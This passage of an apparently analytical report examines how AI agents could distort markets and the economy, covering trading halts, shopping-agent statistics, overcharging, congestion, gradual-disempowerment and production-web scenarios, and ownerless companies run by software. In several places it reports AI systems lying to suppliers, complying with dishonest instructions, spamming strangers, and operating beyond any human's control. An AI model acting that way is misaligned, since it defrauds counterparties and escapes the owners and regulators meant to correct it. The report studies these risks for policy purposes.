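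In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). These warnings are compatible with the April letter because they are mostly about what may happen next, while the letter was about how firms were using agents at the time.

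### What a halt can stop and how it can do harm

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops or slows trading automatically. It gives people time to check the news, find money and look for bargains. In 2010, five seconds was enough for futures. Each mechanism covers only part of the problem:

| Mechanism | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt (in the US, when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day) | All US share trading, usually for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% | Smaller falls, and trading in foreign shares or cryptocurrencies |
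| Price band on a single share | Trades far from the share's recent price | A steady slide, because the band moves with the price |
| Cap on agents' combined trading | Further selling by agents | Selling by everyone else |
| A firm's own stop switch | That firm's agents | Positions they already hold, and other firms' agents |

A halt can also speed up the selling it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Investors who fear being locked in have a reason to sell before prices reach the limit, and an agent can calculate exactly how close prices are to it. Bad economic news also arrived that week, so the halts were probably not the only cause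 of the selling.

Halting trading in one asset can also make others hard to price. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 halts on 471 shares and funds. A fund is worth as much as the shares it owns, so when some of those shares stopped trading, buyers could not tell what the fund was worth, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of the shares they owned.

Stopping agents also carries risks. A switch that turns off every agent using one vendor's model also removes those that were buying. An agent stopped halfway through a hedge (a trade meant to offset the risk of another) leaves its owner exposed. A cap can also be too tight. The strictest one Kohli tested applied on 54% of days, so it would have slowed much ordinary trading.

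### What a supervisor should measure

Volatility is a poor warning sign, since it barely changed in Kohli's simulations while the falls caused by agents grew. More useful measurements are:

- **Agents' combined buying and selling, as a share of daily volume.** Kohli combined swings in this figure with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. The resulting index explained 56% of the variation in later extreme falls across simulated markets, while vendor concentration explained none. Firms could report only totals, with a little random noise added, so that no client's trades become visible.
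- **The response to falling prices.** A supervisor should estimate κ separately for calm and turbulent days, because an average can hide a dangerous change.
- **Selling rules.** Firms can report the loss, volatility or volume at which their agents sell, and how quickly. If half of the money has a limit at 15%, the supervisor knows where the selling will start.
- **Willing buyers.** The size of buy orders near the current price shows how much selling the market can absorb.
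- **Vendors and model versions.** These show how far one faulty update could spread.
- **Human backup.** A drill with the agents switched off shows whether the staff can still do the work.

Danielsson and Uthemann propose a more direct test. A central bank would give the same bad news to many firms' AI systems, add up their responses and feed the result back to them. Repeating this would show whether each round of selling is smaller or larger than the last. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that firms could learn to game the central bank's system, so a supervisor should compare the responses with what the firms' AI systems did in the most recent real sell-off.

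## From single markets to the whole economy

If two vending-machine agents overcharge on one street, the customers there lose money and hardly anyone else notices. For such harm to spread to the whole economy, agents must handle a large share of spending, they must err in the same direction, and better rivals must fail to displace them. A rough formula combines these conditions:

rise in the price level = share of spending × average overcharge × fraction of the time it lasts

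Suppose agents set prices for 10% of spending and overcharge by 15%, but rivals undercut them after three months. Over the year, the price level is on average about 0.4% higher than it would have been (10% × 15% × ¼).

Overcharges and undercharges cancel out in this average, so independent mistakes have little effect on the price level. Hadfield and Koh describe one way the mistakes could push prices in the same direction. A vendor might sell competing firms an agent that earns more by keeping prices high when rivals use it too, and each firm would buy it simply because it had the best record.

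But when every seller overcharges, newcomers have an incentive to undercut them, so the overcharging can last only if something discourages undercutting, such as the threat of a price war or buyers' difficulty in comparing offers.

### How much agents buy

Most headline figures about AI shopping count people who use AI, not agents that buy things. Americans spent $48.6 billion online in the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). On Cyber Monday, visits to shops from AI services were up 91% on the year before, but these were people clicking on links. Salesforce, a business software company, uses an even broader measure, which can count a purchase as influenced by AI even if a person chose the product and paid for it. 钛媒体's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026) reports Salesforce's forecast that AI would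 influence 21% of the world's online sales that week, or $75.8 billion.

Agents themselves place far fewer orders. *美国黑五消费*, from the Chinese business blog 25号观察 (2026), puts their share at 0.4% of online orders and 0.2% of the money spent. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a much lower figure, about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016%.

Part of this 25-fold gap may come from how hard agents are to recognise. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) covers online shops that use the company's fraud checks. It shows that 80% of agents' orders at these shops in late November went through ordinary web pages, where an agent fills in the same forms as a person, and the other 20% went through special checkout systems for agents. Missing every order placed through ordinary pages would explain only a five-fold gap, so the two estimates probably also cover different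 shops.

The 0.4% and 0.2% are also hard to reconcile. Agents' orders in Forter's data average $218, against $98 for people's. If agents placed 0.4% of orders at those prices, they would account for nearly 0.9% of spending, not 0.2%. Applying Forter's order sizes to both counts of orders gives a range of 0.04% to 0.9% of spending, which would be roughly $18 million to $430 million of Adobe's $48.6 billion.

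Either way, agents' share is well below the 10% in the example, but it could reach that level quickly. Orders placed by agents in Forter's data grew 16-fold in the 90 days to 29 November. At that pace, a share of 0.4% would pass 10% in under four months, and a share of 0.016% would take about seven. But much of the growth came after Meta launched its Muse agent in September, so the pace is unlikely to last.

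Muse placed 53% of all agents' orders in the last week of November, so a bias in it would skew more than half of those orders in the same direction. Its rise is also evidence that newcomers can displace established agents. ChatGPT's share was 25% over the whole 90 days but 18% in the final week.

These figures all count shopping orders, so they leave out agents that buy supplies for companies or pay one another for data and computing. They also leave out agents that set prices, which are the source of most of the harm described so far. The best economy-wide evidence on AI pricing measures hiring, not the share of prices that AI sets.

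### What a 15% overcharge would cost

Suppose people spend $10,000 in total, including $1,000 on goods priced by AI agents. The agents raise those prices by 15%, so the overall price level rises by 1.5%. With a demand elasticity of 2, each 1% rise in price reduces purchases by 2%, so people buy 30% less of these goods.

They still buy what used to cost $700 and now pay $105 more for it, which is a transfer to the agents' owners. They also give up $300 worth of purchases. Some of those were barely worth the old price, and others were worth almost 15% more, so the average benefit lost is 7.5%, or $22.50. The standard formula for deadweight loss gives the same result:

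½ × elasticity × (price rise)² = ½ × 2 × 0.15² = 2.25% of the $1,000

That is about 0.2% of total spending. More than four-fifths of what buyers lose goes to the owners, and the rest goes to nobody.

This calculation assumes that the goods originally sold at cost. If sellers were already keeping 20% of the price as profit, the $300 of lost purchases would also cost them $60 of profit, and the result changes considerably:

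| | Goods originally sold at cost | Sellers already kept 20% as profit |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers lose | $127.50 | $127.50 |
| Sellers gain | $105.00 | $45.00 |
| Nobody receives | $22.50 | $82.50 |
| Deadweight loss as a share of all spending | 0.2% | 0.8% |

With the existing profit margin, most of the buyers' loss is waste. An official therefore needs to know how competitive a market was before agents arrived, as well as how much the agents raised prices.

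Pricing errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the price level, but their deadweight losses add up. If half the agents charged 15% above cost and half charged 15% below, the price level would stay the same. The deadweight loss would still be about $22.50, because people would buy too little of some goods and too much of others.

The example is less reliable for larger shares of the economy. In it, people buy 30% less of the affected goods because they can switch to something cheaper. If every price rose by 15% while wages stayed the same, they couldn't do that, so purchases of each good would fall by less than the elasticity of 2 implies. But each hour of work would buy 13% less, and the transfer to owners would be very large. Whether some prices rose or all of them did, the rise would happen once, so it would add to measured inflation for only a year or so, even if buyers kept overpaying.

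The same method gives an estimate of the present risk from shopping agents. If they overpaid by 15% on every order and accounted for 0.9% of online spending, the average price paid online would be about 0.13% higher.

### Congestion when acting is almost free

Besides overcharging, agents could harm an economy by doing too much of something that used to be worth doing. Using a market takes effort, such as finding a price, negotiating or writing a job application, and economists call this effort a transaction cost. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, examines what happens when agents make these costs very small. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs explain why firms exist.

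Job applications show how this can go wrong. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, 100 employers each have one vacancy, and reading an application takes three minutes. If each person applies for ten jobs, an employer receives 100 applications on average and spends five hours reading them. If agents apply for all 100 jobs for everyone, each employer receives 1,000 applications and spends 50 hours reading them, but still hires one person. Applying for every job is sensible for each applicant, because anyone who kept to ten applications would be less likely to be hired.

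The applications also become less informative. A carefully written letter used to show that the applicant wanted this particular job, because few people would write a hundred of them. Once an agent can write these letters without any effort from the applicant, the employer can learn very little from one.

Some data support this mechanism. Shahidi and colleagues cite research on hiring markets and a 2025 *New York Times* report about employers overwhelmed by AI-generated résumés. The claim that similar congestion would slow a whole economy is theoretical.

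The theory is weakest on how recipients would respond. Employers can use agents to read applications, and platforms can charge for sending them. If an employer's time is worth $40 an hour, an application that takes three minutes to read costs $2. A $2 fee would make applicants take that cost into account, and it would make applying a sign of real interest again. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for visits. Congestion is more likely to persist where nobody can charge a fee, as with email, or where access has to be free, as with complaints to a public office. The agents that spammed strangers by email in the 72-hour business experiment paid the recipients nothing.

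### Prices that agents find hard to compare

Shahidi and colleagues think that some sellers would respond to easier comparison by making their prices harder to compare, rather than competing harder. A shop could advertise a $100 chair for $80 and add a $25 handling fee at checkout. It could also sell a slightly different version of the chair on each website, so that no two offers match.

The internet provides a precedent. Many economists expected it to eliminate price differences between shops, but it largely failed to. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they still had reason to limit their searching. When products differ, easier searching can even raise prices. A buyer who finds exactly the right chair is less willing to accept one that is $10 cheaper, so the seller of the right chair can charge more. Agents that match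 people with products very well could strengthen this effect.

Hidden fees work by exhausting a buyer's attention, but an agent can fill in 50 checkout forms without getting tired, so it would find that a chair listed at $80 costs $105 with fees. Sellers would do better to target the agent's decision rules, for example by writing product descriptions that language models tend to favour. Shahidi and colleagues note that firms have already begun to write such content. A trick that works on one popular agent would affect all its users at once.

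Agents could also waste value when they bargain. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can choose how tough their agents are, and often do better with a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are. Suppose a buyer values a used car at $10,000 and the seller would accept $9,000. If the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than $9,300 and the seller's agent refuses to accept less than $9,700, there is no sale, and the buyer and seller together miss out on a $1,000 gain. This problem has been shown only in theory, and an owner who noticed several lost deals could easily soften the agent's instructions.

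### Income that moves to the agents' owners

Income could become more concentrated even in an economy without congestion or hidden fees. Hadfield and Koh's explanation is that AI agents could loosen the limits on how large a firm can grow. A human organisation becomes harder to run as it expands, because people pass on information slowly and managers have to check that they are working. Agents can share information almost instantly, and their designers may be able to train them not to shirk.

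Agents can also improve through use. A firm whose agents handle a million orders collects more training data than one whose agents handle a thousand, so its agents may become cheaper and better and win it still more orders. The firm can copy each improvement to every agent it runs and perhaps use what they have learned to enter another industry. If this feedback is strong enough, a few firms take most of the market, and their owners receive the income that used to go to many companies and their employees.

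Two links in this argument are uncertain. A firm with lower costs earns large profits only if competitors cannot obtain agents that are nearly as good. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to have less pricing power than human experts, because anyone who has the software can copy it at negligible cost. But they also say that if agents perform better with more computing power, access to chips could decide who wins, and the companies that build the largest models already have that access.

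It is also unclear which owners would gain. A shop that rents its agent from a model developer may have to pay the developer much of the extra profit in fees. If every shop rents an equally good agent, competition may lead them to pass most of the savings on to buyers.

The net effect on inequality is smaller than the transfer, since owners also buy things. If the richest tenth of households do half of the spending and own 90% of the businesses, they pay $52.50 of the example's $105 overcharge as customers and receive $94.50 as owners. They gain $42 overall, which the other nine-tenths lose between them. Wider share ownership would reduce that figure even if prices stayed as high.

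### Firms that trade mainly with each other

Some researchers fear that production could stop serving people altogether. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, set out this possibility in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. He called it the "production web". In his story:

1. Companies use AI tools to make management decisions, and those that automate most fully outcompete the rest.
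2. Automated companies prefer to trade with one another, because suppliers run by people are too slow.
3. Mining, manufacturing and transport companies come to supply one another's needs, and less and less of their output benefits people.
4. By the time people recognise the problem, they depend on these companies for basic goods and cannot shut them down.
5. The companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

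A steel company sells to a truck maker, which sells to a mine, which sells ore back to the steel company. All three can keep growing without any of them being malicious.

Critch describes the companies as loosely aiming to maximise production in their own industries, but a profit-maximising company earns money for its owners. If the steel company's owners want houses and holidays, they will take money out of the business to pay for them. The circle of steel, trucks and ore can keep expanding without serving people only if the owners want to reinvest everything forever or can no longer take money out. Critch's scenario is therefore mainly about owners losing control. Obedient profit-maximising agents would not produce its later stages by themselves, though competition could push owners to give up control step by step.

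*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on such a dramatic takeover of production. In their view, economies serve people largely because businesses need them as workers and customers. If AI does nearly all the work more cheaply, wages shrink and people have less money to influence what businesses make. They might still live better than before while controlling a smaller share of the economy, or they might eventually be unable to afford necessities.

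Electricity illustrates the worse outcome. If the supply is fixed for now, households can afford at most 20 cents a unit, and data centres will pay 30, the data centres get the electricity. Nobody has colluded, lied or polluted, so the price is competitive and there is no distortion in this report's sense. Price tests like those for pricing agents would not detect a problem. The harm comes from how money is distributed, and the remedies lie more in taxes, benefits and ownership than in competition law.

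Here the argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all valuable work and on governments failing to redistribute the gains. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments might fail to do so because a government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less, and might respond to them less. This is a serious political argument, but like Critch's story, it concerns a possible future, and neither work contains measurements showing that the process is under way.

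### Falling wages and falling demand

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026) describes a faster collapse. The small investment research firm wrote it as a memo from June 2028, with US unemployment at 10.2% and share prices 38% below their peak. All the figures for events after February 2026 are invented, and the firm introduces the piece as "a scenario, not a prediction".

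In Citrini's scenario, AI improves, so companies lay off office workers. Those workers spend less, which hurts the companies that sell to them. These companies then buy more AI to cut their own costs, and lay off more people. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, companies would cut investment, including in AI. Here they spend on AI instead of wages, so their AI budgets can grow even while their total spending falls.

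Citrini's example is a company that spends $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, then changes to $70 million and $20 million. Wages fall by $30 million, AI suppliers receive another $15 million, and the company saves $15 million. What happens to demand depends on how much of this money people and firms spend. Suppose the workers used to spend 90 cents of each dollar they earned, so their spending drops by $27 million. The table shows how much of that drop others might replace:

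| Who spends the redirected money | Fall in demand per $1 of lost wages | Further wage cuts per $1 of lost demand needed for a runaway loop |
|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers spend all of theirs, owners half | $0.15 | $6.67 |
| AI suppliers spend all of theirs, owners nothing | $0.40 | $2.50 |
| Neither spends anything | $0.90 | $1.11 |

Like a selling cascade, the loop runs away only if each round leads to another at least as large. That would require companies to cut wages by $6.67 for every dollar of lost sales in the first row, which is hard to imagine, but by only $1.11 in the last. The weakest part of Citrini's scenario is therefore the claim that money leaving wages mostly stops circulating.

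Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply by a large trading firm, attacks this claim directly. Owners spend a smaller part of their income than workers do, but they can also invest it, and governments can tax it. AI investment was already running at about $650 billion, or 2% of US output, and building data centres appeared to be increasing construction hiring. Citadel argues that a lasting slump in demand would take five things together:

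- a marked acceleration in the adoption of AI;
- near-total replacement of human labour;
- no response from government budgets;
- very little new investment to absorb the profits;
- computing power that can expand without limit.

Citadel also appeals to national accounting. The value of everything produced equals everything spent on it, so measured output cannot surge while total spending collapses. This is a good reply to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts without reaching households, unless company investment replaces the missing household spending. But it does not rule out a slump, because spending and output can fall together, as they do in any recession. Citrini's imagined economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

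Computing costs could also slow the process. If demand for computing pushes its price above the cost of hiring a person, companies will hire the person. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, a follow-up for Citadel, Flight (2026) argues that shortages of computing and power may limit how many jobs AI replaces. Citrini assumes that a $200-a-month agent can do the work of a product manager paid $180,000 a year. At those figures, the agent's price could rise 75-fold before the manager was cheaper. Computing costs would then do little to slow the process, so a lot depends on whether an agent can do the whole job.

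Neither side's data can settle the argument. Citadel cited US unemployment of 4.28% and an 11% annual rise in job advertisements for software engineers. Those figures suggest that mass displacement had not begun by February 2026, but they do not show what more capable agents would do in 2027 or 2028.

Citrini has a stronger point about debt. If a worker loses a $180,000 salary and an owner spends the money instead, total demand may be unchanged, but the worker still cannot pay the mortgage. Enough such defaults would weaken lenders and could make credit harder to get for everyone. So a large shift in who earns income can cause a financial crisis even if total income holds up. Citadel's reply about total spending does not address this.

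Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that Citrini's scenario was partly responsible for that week's fall in the market. IBM's shares dropped about 13% on Monday 23 February, the day after publication, according to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), but the timing does not establish that the scenario was the cause. Daly's *The Convergence Problem* reports that the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles' *War of the Worlds* broadcast. If the scenario did move share prices, that would show that some investors took it seriously, but it would not be evidence that the mechanism it describes works.

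### Why agents could make the economy more competitive

Citrini's scenario also gives a reason for optimism about prices. Its shopping agents cancel forgotten subscriptions, look for a new insurer every year and compare 20 delivery services before ordering dinner. In the story, this destroys companies that relied on customers being too busy to shop around, but it also removes an overcharge for buyers. According to Citrini, 15–20% of insurance premiums come from customers renewing without checking, which is as large as the overcharge in the example.

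Shahidi and colleagues expect the greatest benefits in markets like these, where firms profit from predictable human mistakes. Many people choose the wrong phone contract because they misjudge how much they will use their phones. An agent with a year of bills could pick the right one in seconds. If enough customers had such agents, a firm would earn little from confusing contracts and have to offer better ones.

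Small savings across many purchases can outweigh a large overcharge on a few. In the example, agents raise prices by 15% on a tenth of spending, which adds 1.5% to the price level. If buyers' agents reduced the price of everything else by 2%, that would subtract 1.8%, and people would pay less overall.

Lower transaction costs could also make new kinds of market practical. For example, matching methods known since 1962 can pair workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. These methods work best when everyone ranks every option, but nobody has time to rank thousands of jobs. An agent could build the ranking from a conversation about what the person wants.

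These benefits depend on whom the agent works for. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which a customer uses across many shops, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's agent is convenient and has detailed information about the platform's products, but it may steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most, or never mention a cheaper shop. Bring-your-own agents compare products across more shops, but platforms have an incentive to block them. Forter advises the shops it serves not to, since blocking these agents also turns away the customers who use them. Andrey Fradkin, one of the five contributors to Shahidi and colleagues' paper, works for Amazon, which has a large stake in which kind of agent customers use.

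Early sales data are consistent with AI helping people shop, but they do not prove it. According to Adobe, visitors who reached US shops through AI services on Cyber Monday were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% the year before. They may have found better products, but people who ask an AI for a specific item may also have already been closer to buying. The higher purchase rate also does not show that these visitors paid lower prices.

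The case for new entry is weaker so far. Agents make it cheap to open a shop, which should put competitive pressure on established sellers, but the 15 agent-run shops in MMM-Bench attracted almost no customers. Buyers' agents might change that, because they have no habit of returning to a familiar website. But agents that choose partly by reviews and past sales will still favour established shops.

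### Figures that would reveal each mechanism

The proposed mechanisms rest on very different kinds of evidence, and a different measurement would reveal each of them:

| Mechanism | Present basis | What would show it happening |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Data on hiring, theory for other markets | Applications or messages per completed deal rise, but the number of deals does not |
| Obscured prices | Data from earlier online shopping, theory for agents | The gap between advertised and final prices widens where agents shop most |
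| Income moving to owners | Economic theory | Profits rise as a share of income, most of all in industries that use agents heavily |
| Production web | Scenario | Automated firms sell ever more to one another, and their owners cannot redirect the profits |
| People losing economic influence | Argument about the future | Wages shrink as a share of income, and households lose access to land, energy or other necessities |
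| Falling demand | Scenario | Wages and total spending fall together while spending on AI keeps rising |
| Stronger competition | Theory, with early data on shopping | Prices fall for the same goods where buyers use their own agents |

Most of these measurements require knowing which transactions involve an agent, and the 25-fold disagreement about Black Friday shows that current counts are poor. Better counts are technically possible with two systems that Forter lists, Web Bot Auth and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which let an agent prove its identity with every request to a shop. If most agents used them, shops could report agents' orders separately, and statisticians could compare the prices that agents and people pay for the same goods.

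## Tracing an agent to an owner who can control it

A verified identity can show a shop which agent placed an order, but an official who wants the agent to behave differently has to find a person who can control it. That is usually easy with a small business. The owner of a kiosk, for example, takes the profit, decides what the kiosk is for, sees what happens in it and can close it. With an AI agent, these four powers can be split among four parties, and sometimes nobody holds one of them.

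### Profit, goal, sight and stop

| Case | Who receives the profit | Who sets the goal | Who can see what the agent does | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's in-house agent | The firm | The firm's managers | The firm, if it keeps and reads the logs | The firm |
| An agent rented from a vendor | The client, after paying the vendor's fees | The client, on top of the vendor's training and default settings | The client sees prices and sales; the vendor may see the model's inputs and outputs | The client or the vendor |
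| An agent held through a shell company | The person behind the shell | That person, or software that the company's rules put in charge | That person; outsiders see only a company name | That person, or a bank or court that can reach the company |
| An agent with its own crypto wallet | Whoever can withdraw the money, possibly nobody | Whoever wrote its instructions, who may have left | Anyone can see its payments, but not its reasons or who is behind it | Whoever controls the wallet or the computer it runs on, possibly nobody |

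If the same name appears in all four columns, ordinary enforcement will probably work. Enforcement is harder when the agent is rented. A petrol station that rents pricing software keeps the extra margin and can cancel the subscription, but only the vendor knows whether the station across the road uses the same program with the same settings. An official who orders one station to stop using the software shuts down only one agent, whereas the vendor could change the program for every client.

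An owner who can see what an agent does may still not check, because they have little reason to read the logs while they are making money.

### Why a broad goal invites cheating

An owner might even prefer not to know. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 people, that tested whether handing a task to a machine makes people more willing to cheat. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported it, and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports average 3.5, so someone who always reports a six earns about 71% more.

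Some participants reported the number themselves. Others had a machine do it and instructed the machine in one of three ways. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, an account from one of the institutions involved, gives the results:

| How participants did the task | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for the machine | About 75% |
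| Chose which earlier player's reports the machine would learn from | About half |
| Chose a point on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

To cheat with exact rules, a participant had to tell the machine to report a six when the die showed a two, but with the scale they only had to ask for profit. Someone who chose a middle setting may not have known how much the machine would misreport, so the last row isn't an exact count of people who decided to lie. But between a third and a half of the participants who set a goal cheated as much as they could.

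Cheating seems to depend more on how vague the instruction is than on whether it goes to a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. The assistants differed much more in how often they complied. Given fully dishonest instructions, people complied 42% of the time in the die-roll task and GPT-4 93%. In a task about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. A human employee who refuses to cheat is a check on a dishonest owner, and these models mostly removed that check. They are old models, though. Newer ones refuse some kinds of fraud but still lie to suppliers, as the vending-machine tests showed.

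"Maximise profit" is a less suspicious instruction in a business than in the die-roll task, where lying was the only way to earn more, because a shop can also find cheaper suppliers or stock better products. When those honest options run out, the instruction still applies, and it does not rule out giving a false quote or ignoring a refund request. If the agent does either, the owner keeps the money and can truthfully say they never asked the agent to lie.

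An owner can close part of this gap with little effort. Of the safeguards that Köbis and colleagues tried, the most effective was a line in the user's prompt that explicitly forbade cheating in the task at hand. General encouragement to behave ethically was less effective. The owner of a vending-machine agent might write "never quote a supplier a price that is not in our records". Even specific bans usually reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the ban on collusion described earlier raised prices with one small model, so the owner still has to check what the agent does.

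### A company with no human member

The owner could also disappear on paper. Many small American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs). Lawyers call the owners of an LLC its members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, sets its rules. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed that an LLC with no members would suit software that does business on its own account. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, set out the argument in four steps in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

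1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and any equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The company is already a legal person, so it can own a vending machine, sign a supply contract and go to court. The program makes the company's decisions without becoming a legal person itself.

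Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member leaves. New York law, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the same law lets an LLC survive for a time without members, so the definition can't settle the matter. The reply is fair, but New York also sets a default time limit for finding a new member. This suggests that its legislators had in mind a temporary gap, such as after an owner's death, so Scherer's doubt about a company permanently without members remains.

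Scherer's objection is much weaker against Bayern's alternatives, which keep members but leave them powerless. Two LLCs can each become the only member of the other. Or an LLC can have 1,000 scattered members and require 990 of them to approve any change. If 20 have promised in advance to vote no, a proposal can get at most 980 votes. Only one state needs to allow such a structure, because other states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

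In a short version of the argument for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern suggests that keeping one human member wouldn't make much difference, since that person's authority over the software may be a formality. But Bayern concedes in the longer essay that a sole member could normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the money. This matters most to an official because a sole member who can rewrite the agreement can also stop the agent, while one of 1,000 members can't.

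A company with no members is still subject to the law. Regulators can restrict what it does, a court may dissolve it, and it loses by default if it fails to answer a lawsuit.

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's method works and considers it dangerous. LoPucki defines an algorithmic entity as a company or other legal entity with no human controller, and expects such entities to do best in crime, where software has an advantage because prison does not deter it and it is hard to catch. The company gives the software an identity, so suppliers and customers need not know they are dealing with software.

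LoPucki argues that four features of company law make this hard to prevent. Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, not just American LLCs. A company can move to another legal system quickly. Governments, especially in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register. Because states compete for registration fees, a state that tightens its rules may lose the business to another.

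The weakest part of the 2018 warning was its assumption that the software could support itself. LoPucki wrote that most commentators thought programs as sophisticated as the best players of chess and Go could run profitable businesses. Eight years later, all 15 agent-run shops in MMM-Bench were losing money after three days. A business that already had customers would be more likely to support the software, but its owner would have to give it away.

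A further objection, which also applies to Bayern, is that a company with no members has nobody to pay its profits to. A founder who wants the money must keep some way of receiving it, such as a "consulting" fee, and an investigator can follow that payment. Truly ownerless companies should therefore appeal mainly to people who don't want the profit, such as enthusiasts, or who want some other result. Ordinary profit-seekers have more reason to use a company that only looks ownerless.

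LoPucki's point about hidden control is the strongest because it applies equally to a person hiding behind a shell company and to software running one. Fixing hidden control would therefore be worthwhile even if no algorithmic entity ever appeared.

### How legislatures have responded

Several American states have passed laws denying that AI is a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and criticises such laws as premature and too categorical. Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it seems to have gone no further. Its sponsor hopes to bring back some of his ideas in new versions, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations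 amid Trump's order* (2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator proposed a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

A law that only denies AI personhood probably doesn't cover Bayern's structure. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes the Idaho and Utah laws as preventing government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. In Bayern's structure, the company is the legal person, so officials don't have to recognise the software at all.

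Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, would void any appointment of an AI system as a director, officer or manager, and would attribute assets that an AI system manages to the person responsible for it. Its sponsor told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". A company could still get around the bill by registering in another state or by appointing a human manager who approves whatever the software proposes.

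Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, may take the opposite approach. In June 2026, a state committee drafted a law that would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" (AIC) inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with relaxed rules (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). An AI agent could direct the AIC, which could own property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

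*Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, from The Innovation Attorney, explains that each AIC under the draft would still have one owner, a human or corporate member, who keeps protection from its debts only on certain conditions. The agent's signature binds the company only if a compliance system can prove that the agent acted within its authority. Allowing a corporate member is a weakness, because that member could be another shell. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reports that Norm Ai, a legal AI company, leads the partnership developing the proposal. Such companies could gain from a law that makes compliance software necessary.

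Nay, Norm Ai's chief executive, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, defend the plan in Fortune (2026). They recall Nay's earlier argument that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a more radical "non-human corporation", which would need no human shareholder, owner or director (summarised in Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*).

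These proposals fit LoPucki's prediction that governments would compete to offer looser rules, but the state bans and the conditions in Delaware's draft are evidence against it. No court appears to have ruled on a company like Bayern's, so the dispute with Scherer is still about what judges would do.

### How an agent holds and spends its own money

A company needs a bank account, and the bank asks who is behind the company, but an agent can make payments from a blockchain wallet without a bank. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and each account on it has a private key, which is a long secret number. To make a payment, the agent specifies an amount and a recipient, and its wallet software signs the instruction with the key. The network's computers check the signature and the balance, then record the transfer without checking whether a person or a program used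 the key.

Giving an agent a blockchain wallet is riskier than giving an employee a company card. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, points out that whoever has the key controls the money, as with cash, and that nobody can reverse a completed payment. The owner keeps the most control if the agent only proposes payments for a person to sign, less if the agent signs them itself within limits the owner has set, and the least if it signs them with no limits.

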